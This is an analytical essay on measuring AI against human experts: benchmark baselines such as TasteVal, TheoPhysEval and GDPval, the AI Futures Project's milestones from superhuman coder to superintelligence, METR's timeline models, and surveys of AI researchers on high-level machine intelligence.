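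Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were also ahead, but by less than the margin of uncertainty. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, most of which was pay.

The lead was much smaller in the quality of the final result. Opus 5.5 improved on a deliberately weak starting solution by only 1.14 times as much as the best expert did. The amount of warning before AI surpasses experts also depends heavily on which measure is used. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, and at that pace an AI would go from half as efficient as the best expert to twice as efficient in six months. Final quality has doubled every 14.6 months, so the same change would take almost two and a half years. Chess programs took about twelve years to get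 from professional level to the human record.

Opus 5.5 did not win by having more original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none whose main component was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions. The strongest experts were better at telling real improvements from chance. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

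Research also involves choosing which problem to work on, which TasteVal doesn't test. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the directions that human researchers in the same areas later pursued. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general direction of a field than at turning it into a concrete approach, and groups of agents up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human level. An AI can therefore outperform good researchers at solving a problem they give it but be worse than they are at choosing one.

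### Physics calculations that corrected the experts

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from 32 contributors for *TheoPhysEval*. One problem is to calculate the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions would turn into light inside a solid. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialities considerably longer. The answers are numbers or sequences that nobody could guess, so a computer can mark them.

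GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web, at an average cost under $3 a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web access both scored 46, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so the models seem to have memorised a large part of the literature. Each system took the test once. With a sample this small, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

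Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues marked several of its answers wrong. They then went back to the expert contributors and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers matched the solutions in every case.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. That is plausible, but no physicist sat the test under the same conditions. The models were instead compared with solutions that the contributors had worked out in their own specialities, sometimes with help from AI. Astra clearly has greater breadth, because no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. The only evidence that it outperforms specialists on their own problems is the handful of cases in which the specialist had made a mistake.

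### What an expert baseline requires

The four projects use the word "expert" for quite different people and turn their work into a standard in different ways.

| Test | Who sets the standard | Number of people | What counts as their performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | professionals with at least 4 years' experience | one per task | one person's finished work |
| Time horizons | specialists with about 5 years' experience | usually few per task | average time of those who succeeded |
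| TasteVal | AI researchers | 24, at least two per task | best attempt at each task |
| TheoPhysEval | physicists who supplied the problems | 32 | the answer supplied with the problem |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, sets out what readers need to interpret a comparison between AI and people. Under the standard, testers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how they performed, and under what conditions. Testers should also justify using anything other than an average, and report important differences between the human test and the AI's. If no people took part, testers should explain why and give another point of reference.

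Using the best attempt instead of the average raises the human baseline. The best of three people chosen at random from a group will on average be at the group's 75th percentile. TasteVal had an average of three experts per task, so its baseline is roughly the 75th percentile of researchers like those it recruited. That is between the thresholds for competent and expert on DeepMind's levels. The recruits came from leading laboratories, so Opus 5.5 beat a strong standard, but the result doesn't show that it is better than the best researcher alive.

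The expert threshold can also depend on the time and tools experts are given. TasteVal's experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now do so at work. They also had to direct an AI coder through written descriptions, and a monitor sent back more than five of their proposals per attempt, mostly for being too vague. For Opus 5.5, it sent back about one proposal for every two attempts. The rejections used no computing time and became rarer as the experts got used to the system, but the same rules may not come equally naturally to people and machines.

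On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.12, slightly above the experts. This fell to 0.54 when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, which is usually hidden in real research. The experts had access to the scoring method, so 0.54 is a lower limit, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance.

METR (2026) proposes comparing AI and people by cost, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. AI is usually ahead on a small budget because its first attempts are cheap, but people may overtake it on a larger one. On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted spending, Opus 5.5 was better and cheaper than the people throughout, so they found no expenditure horizon.

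These choices can greatly change the label an AI gets. Suppose a company plants 100 errors in a set of contracts and an AI finds 80 of them.

| Comparison group | Errors found | Label for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| best of five junior lawyers | 71 | superhuman |
| average of twenty specialists, given an hour | 74 | above expert |
| average of the same specialists, given a day | 86 | below expert |
| best of the specialists, given a day | 94 | far below the best |

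The AI and the contracts are the same in every row. A headline calling the system "superhuman" would be accurate relative to the people who took the first test, but it would seriously mislead a law firm choosing between the AI and its specialists. A law or contract that used an expert-relative threshold would need to specify in advance everything that differs between the rows, since each side would otherwise pick the row that suited it.

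### The objection from uneven ability

A better baseline makes one comparison more accurate, but a more basic objection is that comparisons in separate fields don't add up to a single threshold.

Expertise belongs to a field, and often to a small part of one. A specialist in black holes may not understand the terms in a problem about fluid flow, so no physicist is an expert in all of physics. Great skill in one field also can't make up for a lack of skill in another. Calculating a hundred times faster than a physicist doesn't bring a system any closer to performing surgery. A measure like "expert at 90% of tasks" therefore adds together skills that can't substitute for one another.

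AI's mix of abilities is also unlike any person's, so excelling at a field's calculations doesn't show that it can identify which questions are worth asking. Chandra and colleagues, whose best system was almost perfect at calculation, report that agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details physicists find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. This is the researchers' experience rather than a measurement, but it fits with *IdeaTaste*. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's November tests, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

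The pattern results partly from how developers train AI. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude; a factor of a thousand is the difference between half a minute and a full working day. Morris, Altman and colleagues want developers to publish a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which would show these differences but not reduce them to one number.

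Ability can be just as uneven inside a single narrow field. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has found in its own safety analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Yet in December 2025 it announced a software recall because some of its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo said no one had been injured.

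Judged by injuries, Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver, but they sometimes fail in situations a learner could handle, such as stopping for a school bus. Both facts matter to a regulator, because an average over many miles gives the better estimate of how many people a fleet will hurt, while rare and strange failures show where it still needs supervision. A whole fleet can also share the same mistake in a way that individual drivers don't.

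### Three replies

A defender of expert-relative thresholds can accept that AI performance is uneven and set the threshold by the weakest necessary task. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, and an AI is 99% reliable at nine of them and 50% reliable at the tenth, it completes the job about 46% of the time. Perfecting the nine strong steps would raise that only to 50%, while bringing the weak step up to 99% would raise it to about 90%. The defender would therefore watch the weakest step and give little weight to superhuman performance elsewhere until that step improves.

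The rule is right for work that AI must do alone, such as Karnofsky's feedback loop. It is too strict where people can do the step that AI does badly. A physicist who picks the problem and leaves the calculation to Astra may do far more research than before, even though Astra could not do the whole job. Deciding which steps are necessary also requires knowledge of the job, and a company may reorganise the work to avoid the step that AI does badly.

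A second option is to weight tasks by their economic value, as GDPval partly does. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations by their total wages and valued each task at the time it takes multiplied by the median hourly wage. With this weighting, an AI that is bad at valuable work scores low even if it wins many trivial contests. But wages measure what work is worth while people do it, and they are a poor guide to what it would be worth if AI could do it in unlimited quantities. AI becoming able to replace AI researchers could be the most consequential change of all, but it would barely move a wage-weighted score because those researchers earn a tiny share of all American wages.

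The remaining reply is to replace the single threshold with one for each field. This requires the least evidence, because a company can find out whether AI calculates better than physicists or chooses experiments better than AI researchers without settling how the two abilities compare. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which fields matter. AI research is a strong candidate, for the reason Karnofsky gives, and some companies already use it as a trigger in their safety policies. Even that threshold would need several parts, since Opus 5.5 had passed TasteVal's experts at designing experiments in the same autumn that agents fell short of human researchers in *IdeaTaste*.

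Combining separate thresholds with the weakest-task rule seems the most workable approach. Testers would compare AI with people who do the work on each necessary part of it, and count a field's threshold as crossed only when AI had surpassed them in every part. Value weights would then help decide which fields to test first, without hiding a failure in any field.

### When experts can no longer judge the work

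All of these replies depend on someone being able to tell whether the AI's work is better. In TheoPhysEval, the experts nearly could not. If a tenth of an answer key is wrong, a superhuman AI that makes no mistakes scores 90%, while one that repeats the experts' mistakes scores 100%. Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem because physicists could redo the calculations, which they had reason to doubt only after looking closely at the disagreements.

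Where graders choose between two pieces of work, their own disagreement sets a ceiling. In GDPval, pairs of human graders agreed 71% of the time. As a simplification, suppose one piece is always truly better and each grader independently picks it with probability *q*. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71

which makes *q* about 0.82. An AI whose work was better every single time would then win only about 82% of comparisons. A larger lead would push the figure up if graders could see it, as they could if the rival work were full of mistakes. They could not see it if the lead consisted of, say, a legal risk that no lawyer in the panel had ever thought of. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that their test has no upper limit, because stronger models could replace the human as the opponent. The graders would still be human, however.

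The problem is worse when human choices are the standard. *IdeaTaste* measures agents against what research communities went on to do. That is reasonable while the communities have better judgement than the agents, but an AI with better judgement than its field would propose things the field did not pursue, and would score badly. A low score could therefore mean either that an agent has poor taste or that its taste is ahead of the field's. Today's agents probably have poor taste, given that physicists and METR's staff reached similar verdicts by looking at the proposals themselves.

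Measured outcomes are much more reliable than people's opinions of an experiment. TasteVal bases its score on how well the resulting AI system performs on data it has not seen. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best possible score is far beyond what experts reach. They also compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 instead of directly with people. If a new model needed half the computing time of Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 needed half that of the best expert, the new model's multiplier would be 4. This method works only if the ratio in each comparison stays about the same at every level of performance, which Jaffe and Sherburn assume. The ratio varied up to ninefold from one task to another, so the measured gap becomes less certain with each added comparison.

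The gap between expert and superhuman performance therefore stays measurable in work where results come quickly and need no interpretation, such as a faster program or a proof that a computer can check. In other work, it becomes hard to measure soon after AI surpasses the people who judge the results. METR's staff could reject the evaluations that AI designed because they know from experience what makes one useful. If a later model designed a test for an ability that nobody at METR understood, the staff would have to use the test for a year or two and see whether it predicted anything.

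## The AI Futures Project's milestones between expert and superintelligent

An expert-level threshold gives useful warning only if AI takes a while to get from expert level to far beyond it. Tests against professionals measure AI's ability at one moment, so they can't show how long that transition takes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has divided the gap into milestones and put dates on them. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and has superintelligence by December 2027.

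### Coders, researchers and top experts

The forecast behind the scenario has four milestones. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume the first arrives in March 2027 and estimate when the others would follow if the computing power used for training stayed fixed.

| Milestone | Short definition | Median date | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | does "the job of the best human coder on tasks involved in AI research" | March 2027 | (assumed) |
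| Superhuman AI researcher | does "the job of the best human AI researcher" | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | "vastly better than the best human researcher" | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | "much better than the best human at every cognitive task" | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher only have to match the best person in skill, but they must be far faster and more numerous than people. The full definitions require 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times faster than the best person. An AI that matched the best researcher, but only at human speed and great expense, would be at expert level without reaching either milestone.

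In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a computer model, the *AI Futures Model*. Its first milestone is an automated coder, which "can fully automate an AGI project's coding work". The second is a superhuman researcher, which "can fully automate AI R&D" (research and development) but no longer has to be 30 times faster than people.

The model also includes TED-AI, the "top-expert-dominating AI" that RAND's report lists among its definitions. It is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", and when the group publishes dates for AGI, it means TED-AI. The term seems to come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who has since written a scenario with the group. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, Greenblatt applies it to AIs that "strictly dominate top human experts" in virtually all work that people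 can do remotely, while being at least twice as fast and costing at most five times as much. This is a higher standard, because an AI exactly as good as the best experts would meet the group's definition but not Greenblatt's. Greenblatt also meant to leave aside experience specific to one job, but admitted that the post had not made this clear.

### Superintelligence as a multiple of human differences

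The AI Futures Model uses the differences between people as a unit for measuring superintelligence, which Chalmers's comparison between a superintelligence, a person and a mouse lacked. A superintelligence must outperform the best people at nearly every cognitive task, by a margin "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional".

The threshold depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. Suppose the median professional in a field produces 1 unit of work a week and the best produces 10. On a linear scale, the best person leads by 9, so a superintelligence has to lead the best person by 18 and produce 28. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples. The best person produces 10 times as much as the median, so a superintelligence has to be two more tenfold steps up, at 1,000. Both thresholds fit the short definition, but the second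 is about 36 times the first.

The group's longer definitions do name a scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland specified a logarithmic one in April 2025, which gives 1,000. The December model uses standard deviations. To apply it, one imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the profession, as if from parallel Earths, and finds the share of them that the AI outperforms. A bell curve then converts this share into a number of standard deviations, *s*, and the threshold is the point at which

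*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median))

If the best professional is 3.2 standard deviations above the median, as the best of a thousand people typically is, the threshold is 9.6 standard deviations above it. Fewer than one person in a billion trillion would be that good.

The choice between 28 and 1,000 still depends on how output is distributed in a field. The figure is 28 if output follows a bell curve and 1,000 if the logarithm of output does. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the second pattern for AI researchers. For most cognitive tasks, nobody knows which pattern is closer, so the same definition could be far more demanding in one profession than in another.

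Chess shows that extrapolating from real people and sampling imaginary ones can give opposite results. If the median professional is rated 2200, the lower edge of professional level, the human record of 2882 is 682 points higher. Adding twice that gap to the record puts the threshold at 4246, and the best program of 2020 was almost 700 points short of it. But Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the top programs. If no possible person could match them, the programs outperform everyone on every parallel Earth, which converts to an infinite number of standard deviations and passes the threshold. The choice of method matters more as systems become more superhuman.

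The group also defines the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, if they had all trained professionally for the task. This keeps the threshold from depending on how large or selective a profession is. However, nobody can observe this median, because most of those people never trained for the task.

The estimate of human spread in AI research comes from a very small survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were at the median. The median of eight answers was 6.25 times. About 3.25 of that came from "research taste", skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The definition adds two more gaps of the same size, which squares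 any error in the estimate. If the best researcher has 3.25 times the taste of the median one, a superintelligent researcher has about 10.6 times the taste of the best. By August 2026 Lifland had raised the estimate from 3.25 to 4, which raises the superintelligent researcher's advantage to 16 times.

### Why the milestones concern AI research

Most of the milestones concern AI research because automating it could shorten the time to all the later ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes this hypothesis, which is Karnofsky's feedback loop confined to AI development. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to mass-produce.

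They also expect AI companies to automate research early, because the companies have a strong incentive and plenty of data on how their own staff work, and because the job needs no physical skill. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI is especially good at AI research because companies are trying so hard to make it so.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree. In an Epoch AI article that Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss, they argue that research needs such a wide range of abilities that AI might automate it after ordinary labour, and that research and development accounts for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of AI's economic value may eventually come from elsewhere, but think that research will unlock large new capabilities first. Their point about capabilities matters more for choosing a threshold, because a field that is a small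 part of the economy can still be the right one to watch if progress in it determines how soon AI can do everything else.

The drawback is that the later milestones require AI to be good at everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that going from superintelligence at AI research to superintelligence at all cognitive tasks takes about half the improvement needed to go from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, because much of the skill would transfer. That is doubtful, given how uneven current AI's abilities are. The write-up of the December model describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, so the model's dates for TED-AI and superintelligence deserve less confidence than its dates for coding.

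### Turning years of research into months

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years people would need to complete it without AI's help, and how much the AI available at the start and end of the step would speed up research.

| Step | Years with people alone (80% interval) | Speed-up from start to end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
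| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

At a constant fivefold speed-up, four years of work would take almost ten months, and at a 25-fold speed-up it would take about two months. The speed-up grows during the step, so the simulation gives about four months. The medians for the three steps add up to about nine months, in which AI would do 118 years' worth of human research. The median for all three steps together is longer, at 13 months, because any one of them could take far longer than its median.

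The figure of 19 years follows from the definition of the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI matches the company's median researcher after 10 years' worth of research in total and the best researcher after 15. Total effort therefore has to grow 1.5-fold to cross the human range. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent researcher is two more steps of that size away, so effort has to grow 1.5-fold twice more:

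15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

If AI needed 10 years to cross the human range instead of 5, effort would have to double at each step, and the answer would be 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years. The choice of scale matters just as much. In this example the best researcher is worth about five times the median, so a superintelligent researcher is worth 125 times the median on a logarithmic scale but only 13 times on a linear one. By the same reasoning, people would take about 4 years to reach the linear level, compared with 19 for the logarithmic one.

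Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that the speed-ups are largely guesses. They think a superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. For the superhuman researcher, they tried three methods, which gave speed-ups of 417, 26 and 24 times. They considered the first too high and settled on 25.

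The method that gave 26 starts with a company whose staff all work 30 times faster. Each worker would then have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought, which, judging by two informal polls, would cut the gain from 30 times to about 7. Having 30 times as many workers would multiply the pace by 3, and making them all as good as the best would multiply it by 2.5. But thousands of copies of one AI would share the same blind spots, which would roughly halve the gain.

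Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who expected slower progress. Their median forecast was about seven months from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, and another year to superintelligent researcher.

### Whether research keeps getting faster

The December model simulates the whole process, including growth in computing power, instead of treating each step separately. How quickly AI moves through the steps depends mainly on two opposing trends. AI's research taste improves, so it learns more from each experiment, but new ideas become harder to find.

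The number *b* summarises the balance. It is the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. The table shows how *b* affects ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, when the first takes a year.

| *b* | Meaning | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | each doubling takes 30% less time than the last | 3.2 years |
| 1.0 | all doublings take equally long | 10 years |
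| 1.2 | each doubling takes 20% more time than the last | 26 years |

The *AI 2027* forecast had a *b* of about 0.7. In the December model, *b* is 1.2 with Lifland's median settings and counting only improvements in taste. At that value, the loop alone slows down, so growth in computing power has to supply more of the progress. *b* rose mainly because the December model uses a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on a variety of measures. AI Impacts collected the same kind of evidence for chess and Go.

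A small change in the assumptions can still reverse this result. *b* is below 1 in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as fast as the *AI 2027* forecast. Lifland thinks the model leaves out some things that would speed up progress, such as AI that designs and builds chips. In December 2025, he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would within three.

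An automated coder would therefore provide between a few months and many years of warning. Chess programs provided about twelve years of warning, but they did not help design their successors.

### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says the group never confidently predicted AGI for 2027, though newspapers often reported that it had and then changed its mind. The articles had compared the group's earlier single most likely year with a new median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The two can be years apart when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

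The medians for TED-AI did move considerably.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025 the group moved its dates later, mostly because it corrected its model. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and the computing power needed to run experiments, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. In 2026 the group moved the dates earlier because AI agents had improved at programming faster than it expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It moved both medians for TED-AI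 about a year and a half earlier. The last two entries in the table apply that shift to the January dates.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published in August, made the dates slightly earlier again. It also lowered the probability it gave to very fast crossings, because it added the time needed to retrain a model before it benefits from a new algorithm, which the group had previously left out. The group now states that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

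The August update relies less on METR's time horizons and more on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially, then after *t* months the uplift is

*u* = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *u*₀ is today's uplift and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

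Today's uplift is uncertain. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4, which Kokotajlo suspects is too high, and his lower bound is 1.04. With the other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a forecast of autumn 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030. That two-and-a-half-year range is narrow for such a forecast, and the method has the advantage that companies can measure uplift as they go. But the uplift of 20 at which coding counts as automated is also a guess.

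The group has also graded *AI 2027* against events. In August it judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", proved accurate, but its prediction that China's government would bring the country's AI companies together in one project in the middle of the year did not. These grades cover events before any of the milestones, so they are evidence about how soon AI will reach the gap but provide little evidence about how fast it will cross it.

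Results on research taste are more directly relevant to the step from expert to superhuman. In the model, AI automates coding first and matches the best researchers' taste later. In August, Halstead cited early results from another group, P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. TasteVal then found in October that Opus 5.5 used experiments more efficiently than the best expert attempts, though *IdeaTaste* found AI agents well behind human researchers at choosing what to work on. If AI develops taste in individual experiments before it fully automates coding, the step from automated coder to superhuman researcher could be very short. Kokotajlo and Lifland had given a 15% chance that this step would take no time.

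### Disputes about the definitions

One reader of the April 2026 update objected that defining TED-AI by "virtually all" tasks is useless unless "virtually" has a meaning. The reader compared this to forecasting when spaceships will travel at almost the speed of light, since reaching 99% of that speed is much harder than reaching 98%. The comparison fits AI because its last few weaknesses may take longer to remove than all the earlier ones.

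The December model's notes define a TED-AI as a system that could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if it appeared in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once with half of the country's computing power for AI. A threshold based on jobs is harder to meet than one based on tasks, because the AI has to manage every necessary part of a job, including the part it does worst. The remaining 5% could still include work that everything else depends on. Nobody can run the test as written, so judges would have to estimate the result from trials in a few occupations.

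The automated coder has a similar problem. Under the group's 2026 definition, AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Another reader pointed out in comments the group hosted that no company faces this choice. There is also a wide range between a company that layoffs would cripple and one that has already dismissed its engineers because they weren't worth their pay. A member of the group acknowledged these weaknesses but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. A third reader suggested using the point at which spending on AI reaches a set fraction of payroll, which an accountant could check.

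Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about what an automated coder has to be able to do. Kokotajlo thinks it needs to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person a year, while Lifland's figure is 125 years. Lifland attributes this partly to their different views on how reliable the AI must be and how to count tasks that many people share. The disagreement moves the forecast by only 14 months, because time horizons in the model grow faster and faster, but it would matter much more to anyone trying to judge whether AI had reached the milestone. When a reader noted in August that the two forecasters' dates were not converging even as the milestones drew nearer, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

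### Doubts about a fast crossing

Some critics expect the parts of research that AI can't speed up to limit how fast research can go overall. If gathering data from people takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't speed that up, research can never go more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this counts how long each task takes but not how much it achieves. An AI that chose experiments ten times as informative would speed up progress tenfold even if every experiment took as long as before. Their reasoning is sound, but it assumes that research taste has a very high ceiling. They estimate that the ceiling is at least 1,000 times the best people's level, mainly because the best researchers are so far ahead of the others and show no sign of being near a limit.

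Others think that computing power drives most of AI's progress, and that more or better researchers would soon lack the computing power to run their experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland point to their survey, in which better researchers made a large difference with the same computing power, and to the very high pay that companies offer the best ones. This evidence concerns differences within the human range, so it doesn't show that a researcher far above that range would bring an equally large further gain. The group's later changes to its model have mostly moved it closer to the critics' view.

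METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, criticises the AI Futures Model for its complexity. That model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that governs how time horizons accelerate could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and makes the deliberately cautious assumptions that AI never automates all of AI research and that the tasks left to people limit the speed of research. If *f* is the fraction of tasks that AI can do, automation multiplies the effective amount of human labour by 1/(1 − *f*), so automating half the tasks doubles it and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

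Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and in most of the simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The model has no separate term for research taste and no stage at which AI outperforms the best researchers, yet Kwa regards the outcome as clearly transformative. In this model, the share of the work that AI can do matters far more than how far it outperforms humans at that work.

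## Expert surveys and economic definitions

The AI Futures Project and Kwa calculate their dates from models of AI research. Other forecasters ask people directly when AI will reach a threshold, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some thresholds compare AI with workers or professionals. Others require only an unusual jump in economic output, which is closer to what "transformative" means.

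### Two survey questions with answers 69 years apart

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They ran the survey in October 2023, and a journal published the results two years later. They paid participants, and 15% of the people they contacted took part. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so most of the answers come from people who know AI well but don't specialise in forecasting it.

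One survey question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another concerned full automation of labour, which exists when it is feasible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents had to ignore whether anyone would use the machines and exclude work in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service.

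| | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

The two dates for a 50% chance ought to be close together. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform workers at every task should be able to do every occupation. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* adds that Katja Grace, who led the survey, originally meant "task" to include whole occupations. Respondents got one question or the other at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

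Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains little of the difference in forecasts. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and full automation a 2% chance. For disruption alone to lower the forecast from 30% to 2%, respondents would have had to see about a 93% chance of a disaster halting scientific progress in that time.

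The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Full automation can't happen until the last occupation is automated, and someone who has just thought about one of the hardest occupations to automate will tend to give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

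The word "task" may also suggest something small. It is easier to imagine a machine doing each thing a nurse does than doing the whole job, including the physical work and the emergencies. Some respondents may also have included the time employers need to adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

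The form of the question also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and this group's combined answer was 17 years away. They asked the other half for the chance of HLMI by particular years, and the 50% point was 34 years away. Since changing only the form of the question doubled the estimate, respondents may not have had a very definite event in mind.

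Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Many respondents put the chance of full automation by 2100 close to 0% and many others put it close to 100%, so the median date represents few of their views. Adamczewski also found that people report the HLMI result far more often than the one for occupations, which makes AI researchers seem to expect full automation sooner than their answers imply.

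One of the survey's shorter-term forecasts was badly wrong. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, three years after the survey. The dates for HLMI may therefore also be too late, although success in mathematics is weak evidence about AI's ability to perform surgery or wire a house, which HLMI also requires.

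Grace ran another edition of the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods described that edition's results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 edition as the latest large survey in early 2026. The 2023 answers predate nearly all the AI systems now in use.

### What researchers expected after HLMI

The same survey has some evidence on whether AI must be far above human level to be transformative. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely two further developments would be if HLMI existed.

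| Development | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

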